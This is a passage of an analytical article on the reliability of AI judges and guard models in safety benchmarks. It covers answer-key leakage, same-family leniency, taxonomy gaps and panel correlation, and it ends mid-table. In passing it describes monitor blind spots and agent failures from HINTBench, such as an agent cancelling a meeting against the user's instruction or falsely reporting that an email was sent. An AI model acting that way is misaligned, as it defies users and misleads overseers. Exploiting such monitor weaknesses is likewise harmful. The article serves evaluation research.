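Warning the judges that the record was incomplete restored most of the catches for every judge except Gemma, but it also brought back false alarms. In 48 citations, a newer document had updated the cited one but not replaced it, and the incomplete record was correct about these documents. GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to 8 of these citations with the documents alone, none with the incomplete record, and 8 again with the warning. Gemini went from 6 to 0 and back to 6. The warning seems to have made the judges disregard the record, including the parts that were right, instead of weighing it against the documents case by case.

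An assistant built on Anthropic's models wrote the test software, and one of the judges was also an Anthropic model. This overlap matters less than it would if a model had generated the labels, because the correct answers came from the index's publisher.

The warning worked better here than in most of Kapetanovic and colleagues' tests. Shah and colleagues point out that their warning named a specific, true defect and that the judge had the contradicting documents in view. A general instruction to ignore a score gives the judge nothing to check the score against.

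If a harm taxonomy leaves out a type of harm, a judge may treat the omission as a sign that the content is safe, much as the judges in Shah and colleagues' study treated a missing entry as a sign that a document was current. The study didn't test taxonomies, and the comparison is limited because judges may already have firm views on harm.

### Safety definitions that differ from the judge's own

Judges appear to have their own firm standards for harm. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave thirteen judges a safety policy and then changed it. The original policy covered five kinds of harm, including self-harm, sexual content and misinformation, and allowed neutral information about most of them. Removing the policy changed the judges' average accuracy by no more than about two percentage points. Accuracy under an ordinary policy is therefore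 weak evidence that a judge is using it.

The researchers wrote two altered policies. One classified all mentions of self-harm as safe and all mentions of sexual content as unsafe. The other classified any mention of a listed harm as unsafe, including a question about where to find resources on self-harm. On 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, following the new policies would have required changing more than 15% of verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5% on average.

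The judges could follow an unfamiliar rule when it had nothing to do with harm. Under a policy that made only ball sports unsafe, most judges were more than 95% accurate on texts about sports and other topics. Most also labeled harmful prompts safe, as the rule required. The exceptions included Claude models and Cohere's small Tiny Aya model, which got between 15% and 45% of those prompts wrong. Developers may want some of this resistance, since a judge that accepts any definition of safety is easier to manipulate.

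The words "safe" and "unsafe" seem to be part of the problem. When the researchers replaced them with "category 1" and "category 2" but kept the same definitions, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to the altered policies. Accuracy rose in eight of ten comparisons, but it fell from 68% to 49% when judges assessed replies to the multilingual prompts under the stricter policy, so some of the additional changes were mistakes.

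Judges made more use of information about a prompt's meaning, provided it was new to them. On 194 English prompts that used slang or referred to events after July 2024, a short explanation raised the average F1 score by 0.06 (F1 is 1 when a judge flags every unsafe prompt and no safe one). Similar explanations did not consistently help on the multilingual prompts, where most of the vocabulary was probably familiar to the judges.

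### When judges follow the reference

The judges rejected a false key about *The Jungle Book* but accepted a false record about internet standards. The strength of the judge's own belief explains much of the difference. Lee and colleagues found that judges resisted a wrong key more when it named a famous person, such as Dwayne Johnson as the star of *The Elephant Man*, than when it named an obscure one. They also resisted more on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly. Alloula and colleagues' results fit the same pattern, since judges followed the rule about ball sports and used explanations of new slang, but kept to their trained views on familiar harms.

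The amount of work a judge needs to do to form its own opinion may also matter. It can recall that Shere Khan is Mowgli's enemy, but it has to infer from two abstracts that a standard is outdated, and a line reading "in force" gives it a ready answer. Shah and colleagues can't say whether this explains their results. The judge may instead have trusted the line because it looked authoritative, which was reasonable when nothing suggested that the record had gaps.

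More capable judges may be better at following a key without being better at noticing its faults. GPT-5 followed wrong keys almost perfectly, whereas GPT-4o often did not. With the incomplete record, the newer GPT-5.5 lost 14 of its 23 catches. The tasks differ too much for a firm comparison, but the results give no reason to expect better instruction-following to expose errors in a key.

How much a judge relies on the answer key probably varies across safety labels. For a plain request to help with violence, the judge is likely to apply what it learned in training, even if the developer's policy differs. For a borderline label, such as whether an agent's wasteful execution counts as a safety failure, training is likely to have less influence, and the judge may follow whatever label it is given. No study here directly compares clear and borderline safety labels.

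### Mistakes that the key and the judge share

Neither tendency helps when the judge would make the same mistake as the key, because it reaches the same wrong verdict whether it follows the key or relies on its own answer. These items make up *c* in the agreement formula.

For factual questions, Lee and colleagues came close to testing this directly. They took the questions that each judge had answered differently from the original key and made the judge's own answer the new key. For example, the original key gave "separationism" as the word for the separation of church and state, and GPT-4o had answered "secularism". The judges followed the new key about as accurately as they followed the original one, so they passed answers that repeated their own mistake and rejected answers that the original key counted as correct.

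More encouragingly, the judges followed the original key about equally well on these questions, even though it contradicted their own answers. They were probably unsure of many of these answers, and a correct key from another source was enough to override them.

Extending this to safety labels is an inference, because none of these studies gave a judge a safety key containing the judge's own mistakes. The closest evidence comes from the messaging data, where GPT-4.1 repeated 66% of the classifier's errors without seeing them and 82% when it could see them. Fixed safety definitions could similarly lead to shared mistakes. If a developer's policy differs from what models learn in training, the labeller and the judge may both apply the learned version and agree on a label that contradicts the policy.

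Suppose a key wrongly marks 10 of 100 items as safe, and the judge would also call 6 of those 10 safe without seeing the key. The judge repeats all 10 mistakes if it always follows the key, and if it ignores the key it corrects 4, repeats 6 and may make new mistakes on other items. Among these 10, telling the judge to trust the key more or less can only affect the 4 items on which the two differ. Finding the other 6 requires a label from a person or system that doesn't share the mistake and hasn't seen the key, since a visible label can strongly influence a verdict.

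## Same-family grading in published safety benchmarks

Developers of safety benchmarks often use leading models as judges and then test the same models or their relatives. Some have checked whether the judges were lenient towards their own families. These checks cover real safety verdicts, but the judges' families weren't assigned at random, so if a judge flags fewer of its relatives' replies, the reason could be bias towards them, leniency towards all models, or that those relatives are safer.

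Comparing several judges on the same outputs helps separate these explanations. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of attacks hidden in the material that agents read, had GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each judge whether the attack had succeeded in 2,996 agent records. For agents built on GPT models, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts gave an attack success rate 1.0 point below the average of the other two judges. For all other agents, its rate was 1.5 points above that average. Relative to the other judges, GPT-4o-mini was therefore 2.4 points more lenient towards its own family than towards other agents (calculated from unrounded figures). This leniency doesn't show in the overall rates, where GPT-4o-mini was the strictest of the three judges.

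### Child-safety prompts and a panel led by Claude

The most detailed check is in *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), which tests how models respond to early signs of danger to children. In some of the 500 prompts, a child has become attached to a chatbot or mentions self-harm. In others, someone wants help winning a child's trust or finding out where a child lives. Language models wrote the prompts, and a clinical psychologist and a child-protection practitioner each reviewed the prompts in their own field. The paper doesn't name the models that wrote the prompts, so readers can't tell whether they were related to the judges or to the models under test.

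Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judge each reply on a scale from 1 (safe) to 5. Each judge also gets four similar replies labelled by people. The final score is a weighted average (70% Claude, 25% GPT, 5% Gemini), and a reply is unacceptable if it scores at least 1.7. Claude alone can therefore fail a reply, because a 2 from Claude and a 1 from each of the others gives exactly 1.7. If Claude gives a 1, the reply fails only if GPT gives at least a 4, or a 3 together with a 5 from Gemini.

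The researchers chose these weights because they best matched human labels. The weighted panel's kappa with those labels was 0.55, compared with 0.50 for an equally weighted panel and 0.52 between two parents who labelled the same replies. But with these weights, a Claude judge dominates the scoring of a benchmark on which the two Claude models have the lowest failure rates.

| Model | Replies judged unacceptable | Adjusted log-odds relative to Claude Opus 4.6 |
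|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.3% | not included |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.0% | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | not included |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.9% | 0.92 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33.1% | 0.95 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 33.6% | 1.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.0% | 1.83 |

The last column comes from a regression that estimates the effect of family. It uses 7,489 verdicts by single judges, which is 500 prompts times five models times three judges, less 11 missing verdicts. If *p* is the probability that a judge calls a reply unacceptable, the regression is

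$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta F + M + J$$

Here *F* is 1 when the judge and the model belong to the same family and 0 otherwise. *M* adjusts for how often each model's replies fail, and *J* for how strict each judge is. Grok and Kimi have no relatives on the panel, so the verdicts on their replies help show how strict each judge is with unrelated models.

The estimate of β is −0.350, so sharing a family multiplies the odds of an "unacceptable" verdict by *e*<sup>−0.35</sup>, or about 0.70. A reply with a 30% chance of failing under an unrelated judge would have about a 23% chance under a related one.

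The published p-value, 2 × 10⁻⁹, makes this result look more certain than it is. The verdicts come from only 15 combinations of judge and model, and three of those are same-family. If judges also treat particular models differently for reasons unrelated to family, such as how a model phrases its refusals, β may include some of that difference. The estimate is also an average over the three families, so it doesn't show how lenient Claude was towards Claude.

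The bias is too small to explain the main differences between models. If the average effect applied fully to the panel's verdict on Claude Opus 4.6, removing it would raise that model's failure rate from 7.0% to about 10%, still far below Gemini's 31.9%. The adjusted figures put the five models in the same order as the raw failure rates, but Gemini, Grok and Kimi are so close together that their order means little in either case.

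The researchers also recalculated the results with equal weights and with two panels that excluded Claude. Claude Opus 4.6 still had a relatively low failure rate and GPT-5.4 a relatively high one, even though GPT-5.4 was one of the two remaining judges. The results changed most when Gemini was the only judge, but Gemini's verdicts also agreed least with human verdicts.

### Leniency or correct judgment

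The regression compares the judges with each other and doesn't use the human labels. Suppose that, after adjusting for strictness, a Claude judge flags 10 of 100 Claude replies and unrelated judges flag 14. If 14 are unacceptable, the Claude judge has missed four. If only 10 are, the unrelated judges have wrongly flagged four. Both cases produce the same β, although the Claude judge is biased only in the first.

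On this benchmark, Claude's large weight suggests that its scores track human opinion well, so it may be right to pass some replies that the other judges flag. It may also miss a danger in a reply for the same reason that it wrote the reply. If all three judges miss the same danger, β doesn't change, because the regression detects only differences between judges.

Human labels could help settle the question. The researchers have 1,021 of them, covering replies from five models to 205 prompts. They could take the replies that people called unacceptable and compare how often each judge passed replies from its own family and from other families. Awuni and colleagues made a similar adjustment in their experiment on general answers. The human labels are noisy, since two parents agreed on only 78% of replies, but they are independent of the judges' families.

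### Checks on other benchmarks

Another way to look for bias is to replace the related judge. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro vote on whether an agent's next action was safe. For four of the tested models, it then replaced the judge from the same company with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and repeated the vote on 250 items. The share of actions judged safe fell by 0.4 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Claude Opus 4.6. All four changes are in the direction expected if judges favor models from their own company, but every confidence interval includes zero.

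When one judge on a three-judge panel is replaced, a small change in the panel's result can hide a larger bias in that judge, because its vote matters only when the other two disagree. If they disagree on a fifth of the items, a 2-point change in the panel's result means that the original judge and its replacement differ by 10 points on those items.

For this benchmark, the panel's general accuracy is a bigger concern. Three human annotators assessed each of 84 actions without seeing the judges' labels. A five-judge version of the panel matched the human verdict on 79% of the actions. The match rate was 97% when the judges were unanimous, but only 63% for the majority verdict when they were split.

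*DistressBench* (2026) tests how models support people in crisis, and 11 of its 25 models have a related judge on the panel. Its developers removed each judge in turn and checked whether scores for models in that judge's family fell more than the judge's general leniency would predict. Two Meta models differed from the prediction by 0.007 and 0.010, less than the typical scatter of 0.016, and a third differed by 0.022. The rankings with and without the related judges had a correlation of 0.945, and the same model came first in both. A Gemini model had also drafted the grading criteria that the Gemini judge applied, and the checks left that link in place.

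*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tests whether models that read images and text give in to users who are wrong. It uses the same regression design as *CAREBench*, and its only sign of a family effect was that Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded its own answers slightly more strictly than expected.

*aipsy-judge* (2026), a study of psychological safety in chatbots, reports a much larger effect. A Gemini judge gave its own replies an average score of 4.14, while GPT-5 and Claude gave them 3.16. The study calls the difference of 0.99 an own-family premium. But the Gemini judge also scored replies in general about 0.70 higher than the other two did, with an overall average of 4.56, compared with 4.05 for GPT-5 and 3.67 for Claude. Subtracting that general difference leaves an own-family effect of roughly 0.3. The true figure is somewhat higher, because the overall averages include Gemini's own replies.

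A judge's general leniency can affect the measured failure rate more than whether it belongs to the same family as the model under test. In that study, the Gemini judge flagged 9.7% of replies for poor handling of a crisis, while the Claude judge flagged 30.8%. For unsafe advice, the figures were 1.5% and 15.3%. Switching from one judge to the other would change the failure rate by a factor of three to ten, even if neither judge was related to the model under test.

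### One model as client, attacker and judge

*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) found no pattern by model family, but its test could easily have missed one. Eight models acted as mental health counsellors. GPT-4o-mini played a client who tried to draw out harmful replies and changed approach after each failed attempt. GPT-4o-mini also judged the conversations. A conversation counted as harmful if its severity was at least 2 out of 5.

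To check for self-preference, the researchers had a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, assess the counsellors' replies. They reasoned that self-preference would produce unusually high agreement between the judges on replies from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The judges agreed on 60% of the replies from GPT-3.5, 62% from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 41% from Llama 3.1.

However, the agreement rate does not show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. If the Gemini judge is always right and GPT-4o-mini misjudges 20 of 100 GPT-3.5 replies, they agree on 80% whether GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed those 20 or wrongly flagged them. Self-preference in GPT-4o-mini could even lower agreement on GPT-3.5, since there is no reason to expect the Gemini judge to share it. The useful comparison would be how often each judge flagged each counsellor, as in the *INFUSE* check.

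For most counsellors, the two judges agreed little more often than chance. They agreed on only 41% of Llama's replies, which suggests that one judge flagged most of them and the other flagged a minority. The harm rates therefore depend heavily on which judge's threshold is used.

Two counselling experts also assessed 100 dialogues without seeing GPT-4o-mini's verdicts. GPT-4o-mini agreed with them on 87% and 80% of the dialogues they could classify, but the kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.33 and 0.39. The published percentages imply that the model flagged 5 of the 9 dialogues that one expert considered harmless and 14 of the 23 that the other did. These samples are small, but they suggest that GPT-4o-mini often flags harmless dialogues.

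False alarms matter more here because the attack stops as soon as the judge reports harm. If a judge wrongly flagged 20% of harmless conversations at random, five attempts would produce at least one false alarm 67% of the time. Reported success rates across the eight counsellors ranged from 53% to 87% with a single attempt and from 91% to nearly 100% with repeated attempts. Much of that rise may be real, since the attacks also improved, but some of it could come from finding conversations that GPT-4o-mini wrongly flags as harmful. The cross-judge check doesn't address this because it tests the judge's link to the counsellor, not its link to the simulated client.

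### Models that misread refusals

Judging whether a reply is a refusal seems easier than judging whether it is harmful, but small models often get this wrong too. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) had several models classify replies as refusals or not. They used ChatGPT-5 as the reference because its counts matched human counts best on 200 replies to 10 prompts, with a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.79 for GLM-4. Both correlations compare totals for each tested model, so they can miss opposite errors that cancel out.

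SmolLM2 and GLM-4 classified nearly all of their own families' replies to harmful prompts as refusals, including some that ChatGPT-5 counted as compliance. Qwen3's labels also showed perfect or nearly perfect refusal, which ChatGPT-5's labels didn't support. These errors make a model look safer than it is, but they may reflect general leniency rather than a preference for models from the same family. Several judges made the opposite error on models the researchers had altered so that they would stop refusing.

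### Re-scoring the same outputs

A developer can also have a different evaluator score the same outputs. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* for NEST, their method of training models to explain why a request is harmful instead of giving a stock refusal. They trained versions of Llama 3 8B on different kinds of safe reply and tested them on 520 harmful requests. Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, labelled the outputs safe or unsafe. GPT-4o graded them with StrongREJECT, which scores how convincing and specific a harmful answer is, and with a separate rubric for actionable detail. Lower figures are better on all three measures.

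| Training replies | Unsafe (Llama Guard) | StrongREJECT score | Actionable detail | Actionable detail, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (uncensored base model) | 92.5% | 0.261 | 27.5% | 6.5% |
| Stock refusals | 44.6% | 0.290 | 23.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama's ordinary replies | 37.5% | 0.260 | 21.9% | 3.3% |
| NEST | 35.6% | 0.230 | 20.8% | 5.2% |

NEST comes first on three of the four measures, as it did with the original judge, but the order of the other models changes. Llama Guard rates the uncensored model as by far the worst, while StrongREJECT gives a worse score to the model trained on stock refusals. This is probably because Llama Guard flags any unsafe reply, whereas StrongREJECT gives a low score to a harmful reply that is too vague to be useful.

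NEST's lead over Llama's ordinary replies is also small, at about ten of the 520 outputs under Llama Guard and six under the rubric for actionable detail. The lead reverses at the stricter threshold, where 27 of NEST's outputs contain highly specific harmful detail, compared with 17 of the ordinary replies.

Zhang and colleagues describe Llama Guard as an independent evaluator, but it belongs to the Llama family, as do the student and the model that wrote the training replies. This relationship is unlikely to explain NEST's lead over the ordinary replies, since a Llama model wrote both sets. It could have helped both sets against the stock refusals, although GPT-4o, which is unrelated to Llama, also scored both ahead of the refusals on StrongREJECT.

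## Tests outside the taxonomy that produced the training data

A new judge can correct verdicts, but only on the outputs in the test. If the taxonomy omits a type of harm, the generator is not prompted to write examples of it, so the test usually can't show that a guard model misses it. An example may occasionally end up in a record labelled safe, where an independent judge could catch it, but evaluators can't rely on this happening.

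Take a hypothetical guard that flags 95% of harms inside its taxonomy and 40% of harms outside it. If 20% of the harms in real use are outside, its overall recall is

$$0.80 \times 0.95 + 0.20 \times 0.40 = 0.84$$

The guard's recall is 95% on a test built from the same taxonomy as its training data. Out of 100 real harms, however, 20 are of types outside that taxonomy, and the guard catches 40% of those. It misses 16 harms in total, 12 of them outside the taxonomy, so its overall recall is 84%. The 11-point gap equals the share of harms outside the taxonomy multiplied by the difference between recall inside and outside it (0.20 × 0.55). The test can't measure that share or the recall on those harms, whoever grades it, because it doesn't include them.

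### How much a taxonomy can leave out

*Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (Davidson, Seguin and colleagues, 2026) compared taxonomies written by a language model with taxonomies written by experts. Its system, Simula, prompts Gemini 2.5 Flash several times for the subcategories of each category, then has it criticise and revise the list. The table compares Simula with simpler prompting that skips these steps. One of the topics was harmful online content, which the experts divided into hate and harassment, self-inflicted harm, ideological harm and exploitation, each with more specific types.

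| Measure | Simula | Simple prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Expert categories that the model's taxonomy also contained | 74.9% | 58.8% |
| Model's categories that were relevant and not duplicates | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| Relevant new categories, relative to the number of expert categories | 86.5% | 41.2% |

Simula missed a quarter of the experts' categories, though nearly everything it produced was relevant. Simple prompting produced as many good categories as the experts had but missed 41% of theirs, so a taxonomy's length is poor evidence of its coverage. The categories that the experts lacked suggest that their taxonomy had gaps as well. But a language model decided which categories matched and which additions were relevant, so these scores are partly circular. They also give every category equal weight, although the quarter that Simula missed could account for much more or much less than a quarter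 of real harms.

Davidson and colleagues also found that real datasets in fields such as law and cybersecurity almost always covered less of their subject than Simula's generated data. They measured coverage with the same Simula taxonomies that had guided the generated data, so a topic that appears in the real data but not in the taxonomy doesn't raise the real data's measured coverage. They acknowledge that their conclusion assumes the taxonomies are comprehensive.

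AgentDoG's developers found gaps in their own taxonomy within a year. *AgentDoG 1.5* reports that the original fixed categories could no longer capture the risks of new kinds of agents. The new version's additions include bypassed approvals, malicious instructions planted in code repositories, and legal and compliance harm.

### Filtering by model consensus

Filtering can remove a type of harm even when the taxonomy includes it. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 300-million-parameter guard model that a team at Apple trained to classify prompts. Language models expanded and paraphrased human-written examples into a million prompts, half of them meant to be safe and half unsafe. The initial safe and unsafe labels were unreliable, so the pipeline includes a consensus filter.

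Several language models judge each prompt by majority vote. The filter drops a prompt if the judges confidently contradict its label, or if the label names a type of harm they don't identify. One human-written self-harm example is a request for songs "for when everything feels pointless and empty". Judges could easily call a prompt like that safe, and the filter would then drop it. Ilin and colleagues don't report what this step contributed on its own.

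Such a filter works less well when the checker shares the labeller's mistakes. Suppose 150 of 1,000 items have wrong labels. Two hypothetical checkers each discard 10% of the correctly labelled items, but the one unrelated to the labeller catches 80% of the wrong labels, while the related one catches only 30%.

| | Unrelated checker | Related checker |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels removed | 120 of 150 | 45 of 150 |
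| Correct labels removed | 85 of 850 | 85 of 850 |
| Items kept | 795 | 870 |
| Wrong labels among the items kept | 30 (3.8%) | 105 (12.1%) |

The related checker barely improves on the original 15%, and a checker that caught only 10% of the wrong labels wouldn't improve on it at all. Yet the dataset may look better after the related checker has filtered it than after the other checker has, because more items pass. Running either checker again wouldn't reveal the difference, because each has already removed every item it disputes and so agrees with 100% of the labels that remain.

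Simula's filter gives some evidence that a model is worse at catching its own mistakes than planted ones. The filter prompts Gemini 2.5 Flash in separate calls to judge whether an answer is correct and whether it is incorrect. On mathematics problems, Davidson and colleagues planted errors in correct answers and used the detection rate to predict how much filtering would raise accuracy. When Gemini filtered its own answers, accuracy rose by less than predicted. On law exam questions, where Gemini's accuracy was only 57%, the filter rejected 61% of the generated items.

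A filter is unlikely to discard correctly labelled items at random. If judges recognise only 20 of 100 correctly labelled examples of an unfamiliar harm, the filter may remove the other 80. A test set put through the same filter will lose similar examples, so the guard's score won't reflect the gap in its training data.

In another of the Apple experiments, the team kept only generated prompts that resembled validation examples from ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts. This raised the guard's F1 score on ToxicChat from 0.55 to 0.77. Because the filter favored prompts similar to ToxicChat's, the gain reflects a better fit to that dataset and may not carry over to others.

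The final Apple guard had an F1 score of 0.848 on WildGuard, whose training examples were part of the guard's training data, compared with 0.758 for the best earlier guard. On an OpenAI moderation dataset that was not in the training mix, it scored 0.615 against 0.814. Ilin and colleagues suspect that the OpenAI dataset covers types of harm missing from the training data, but they didn't break the score down by type. The guard scored well (0.874) on HarmBench, which was also outside the mix, but HarmBench contains only unsafe prompts, so flagging too much doesn't lower a guard's score.

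### AgentDoG on its own test and on others

AgentDoG is a better case for comparing familiar and unfamiliar tests, because separate teams have published results for the same guards. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, April 2026) tests guards on agents that go wrong without any attack. In one record, an agent cancels a meeting after the user tells it not to. In another, an email fails to send and the agent reports that it was sent. The records average 24 steps, compared with about 9 in ATBench.

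HINTBench is outside AgentDoG's data pipeline but only partly outside its taxonomy. *AgentDoG* already lists internal failures as a source of risk, and it lists unconfirmed actions and inaccurate information as ways an agent can fail. HINTBench also has its own taxonomy, with five constraints that an agent can violate. Models helped write the benchmark's 400 unsafe and 136 safe generated records. Three annotators reviewed 1,147 candidates, and the researchers used only those that all three accepted. Requiring all three to agree probably made the labels more reliable but removed borderline cases.

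The table gives the share of unsafe records that two AgentDoG models flagged and the share of safe records they passed. For every test except HINTBench's generated records, the share of safe records passed was calculated from other published scores. R-Judge and ASSE-Safety are benchmarks from other teams.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B: unsafe flagged | Qwen2.5-7B: safe passed | Llama3.1-8B: unsafe flagged | Llama3.1-8B: safe passed |
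|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench, first release | 95.6% | 79.2% | 98.4% | 76.8% |
| R-Judge | 97.3% | 85% | 97.3% | 57% |
| ASSE-Safety | 77.4% | 83% | 87.2% | 74% |
| HINTBench, generated records | 95.8% | 7.4% | 91.5% | 14.0% |
| HINTBench, reconstructed real cases | 56.7% | 56.7% | 80.0% | 50.0% |

Wang and colleagues didn't test the 4-billion-parameter AgentDoG, which had the highest accuracy on ATBench (92.8%), so that figure has no counterpart on HINTBench.

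The Qwen model passed only 10 of the 136 safe records in HINTBench's generated set, so its recall on unsafe records, which was about as high as on its own test, is misleading on its own. Its overall accuracy was 73.3%, below the 74.6% it would have scored by flagging every record. This is the opposite of the problem in the 84% example, where the guard missed harms outside its taxonomy. A guard that flags nearly everything catches new harms without distinguishing them from safe behaviour, which makes it unusable for ordinary work.

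The false alarms may come from how AgentDoG's developers generated safe examples. In those examples, the agent notices a planted risk and deals with it, while HINTBench's safe records describe ordinary work without an attack. A guard trained on AgentDoG's examples might flag a HINTBench record as unsafe because it contains no defensive move. Neither team tested this explanation.

Some flagged records may be unsafe by AgentDoG's definition but not by HINTBench's. HINTBench excludes ordinary errors without serious consequences, whereas AgentDoG's taxonomy includes wasteful execution. The guards ran with their own standard instructions, so they did not receive HINTBench's definition. Wang and colleagues therefore present the results as a test of the guards as released, not of what they could achieve after adaptation.

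However, the Qwen model did miss harms in the reconstructed real cases, which the researchers based on safety audits of office agents. It flagged all six unsafe cases in which an agent skipped a required step, but none of the six in which an agent relied on a tool or permission it didn't have. It flagged only two of the six in which an agent got facts wrong, although its taxonomy includes inaccurate information. With six cases of each kind, these rates are very uncertain, but they suggest that listing a harm in the taxonomy doesn't ensure that a guard will detect it.

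### Circularity and distribution shift

A guard can score lower on an outside test than on a familiar one for two reasons. Circularity inflates the score on the familiar test. Distribution shift lowers the guard's real accuracy on the outside test, where the records differ from its training data in length, style or subject. This can happen even if every label is correct.

Guards from other developers offer a rough comparison, since they weren't trained on data from AgentDoG's pipeline. The table uses HINTBench results from a set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe records, as in the first release of ATBench, so random guessing would score 50% on both.

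| Model | ATBench, first release | HINTBench, generated records | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG, Qwen2.5-7B | 87.4% | 51.8% | 35.6 |
| AgentDoG, Llama3.1-8B | 87.6% | 53.5% | 34.1 |
| ShieldAgent | 76.0% | 54.1% | 21.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 84.6% | 76.8% | 7.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 53.3% | 51.0% | 2.3 |

ShieldAgent also fell almost to chance, so a large drop can happen without a shared pipeline. AgentDoG's drop was 12 to 14 points larger, but only because it started higher. Its higher starting score could reflect real skill on the kind of record ATBench contains or shared errors, and these results can't show which.

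The other comparisons help less. Llama Guard was already near chance on ATBench. Qwen3-235B, a general model, received HINTBench's definitions in its instructions, but the guards did not. Even the ShieldAgent comparison is uncertain, because the two papers cite different sources for a model of that name.

AgentDoG's results on the second release of ATBench point more clearly to distribution shift. That release came from AgentDoG's own laboratory and keeps the same three questions, but the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter AgentDoG fell from 92.8% to 64.0%. It still flagged 89% of unsafe records, but the share of safe records it passed fell from 90% to about 39%. Almost all the verdicts in the second release came directly from the pipeline, so shared labelling errors should have had more opportunity to raise the score, but any such benefit was too small to offset the change in the records.

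In the laboratory's tests on newer kinds of agents, the 4-billion-parameter version of AgentDoG 1.5 scored 80.0% on records from coding agents and 84.0% on records from agents that keep their state between sessions. These scores don't show how it would handle an unfamiliar setting, because the developers first gave it additional training on records in those formats.

Distribution shift affects judges too. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), Schwinn and colleagues found that judges validated on familiar outputs can perform close to chance on unfamiliar ones. They had labels only for outputs that a judge had already flagged, so the finding is weak evidence about how often judges miss harm. But it does mean that even if a judge comes from an unrelated model family and agrees well with people on one dataset, it still needs checking on the outputs it will grade.

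An experiment can separate the two effects only if it changes one thing at a time. Yuan and colleagues replaced only the answer key, and the preference leakage experiments changed only the judge. HINTBench changed the records, taxonomy and definition of safety together, so it shows that AgentDoG's results don't carry over but can't show why. Davidson and colleagues measured omissions directly, but not how those omissions affect a guard's performance.

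AgentDoG's developers could measure how much omitting a category from the training data lowers a guard's recall, because their pipeline chooses a category before it writes a record. They could train two guards on equal amounts of data, one with the category and one without it, and compare their recall on the same new records from that category. To measure the effect of shared labelling errors, people who hadn't seen the existing labels could relabel a sample of ATBench. Any change in a guard's score on that sample would come from the labels alone, because the records would be the same.

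## Measured independence of panels of judges

Developers often replace a single judge with a panel of models from different companies and take the majority verdict. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) made an influential case for this by comparing GPT-4, then the usual judge, with a panel of three smaller models: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. On three sets of factual questions, the panel's kappa with human verdicts was between 0.76 and 0.91, compared with 0.63 to 0.84 for GPT-4, and the panel cost less than a seventh as much. Its errors also varied less from one tested model to another (a standard deviation of 2.2 points, against 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone), which suggests that the members' biases partly cancelled out.

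The panel beat GPT-4 largely because GPT-4 was weak at this task. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was relying on its own knowledge instead of the reference answers, and telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on one set from 0.63 to 0.73. The panel's kappa was higher than its best member's by 0.014 and 0.004 on two of the sets and lower by 0.006 on the third.

### The effective number of judges

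A panel can improve on its members only where they make different mistakes. The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the panel:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the error correlation φ averaged over all pairs of judges. The formula comes from the variance of the share of judges who are wrong on an item. If every judge has error rate *a*, that variance is *a*(1 − *a*)/*n* when the judges are independent. Correlation multiplies it by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, so the panel is only as informative as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges.

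Three judges with *r* = 0.60 are equivalent to 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.60), or about 1.4 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation helps very little. For *n* judges, the formula is equal to 1 ÷ (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*), which rises towards 1/*r* as *n* grows but never exceeds it.

| Average error correlation | 3 judges | 9 judges | 100 judges | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 3.46 | 4.81 | 5 |
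| 0.4 | 1.67 | 2.14 | 2.46 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.36 | 1.55 | 1.66 | 1.67 |

The effective number of judges doesn't determine the accuracy of the majority vote. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 20 of 100 items, and each pair shares 10 mistakes. The effective number is 1.7. If all three share the same 10 mistakes, the majority is wrong on only those 10 items. If each pair shares a different 10, the majority is wrong on 30, more than any single judge.

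A useless judge can also raise the effective number. Adding a coin flip to the three judges with *r* = 0.60 halves the average correlation, because the coin's errors are uncorrelated with the other judges' errors, and the effective number rises from 1.4 to 2.1. The effective number is therefore useful only alongside the judges' accuracy.

### Nine judges and thirty-two judges

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, mostly on language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority label from 100 people per item. On the main dataset, MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

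To predict how accurate an independent panel would be, Kohli estimated how often each judge confused each label with another, separately for items with low, medium and high human disagreement. Kohli then simulated the panel by drawing each judge's vote independently at those rates. The table compares this prediction with the real panel's accuracy on three inference datasets and on RewardBench, a set of pairs of replies in which one is known to be better.

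| Dataset | Effective judges | Panel accuracy | Predicted if independent | Best single judge |
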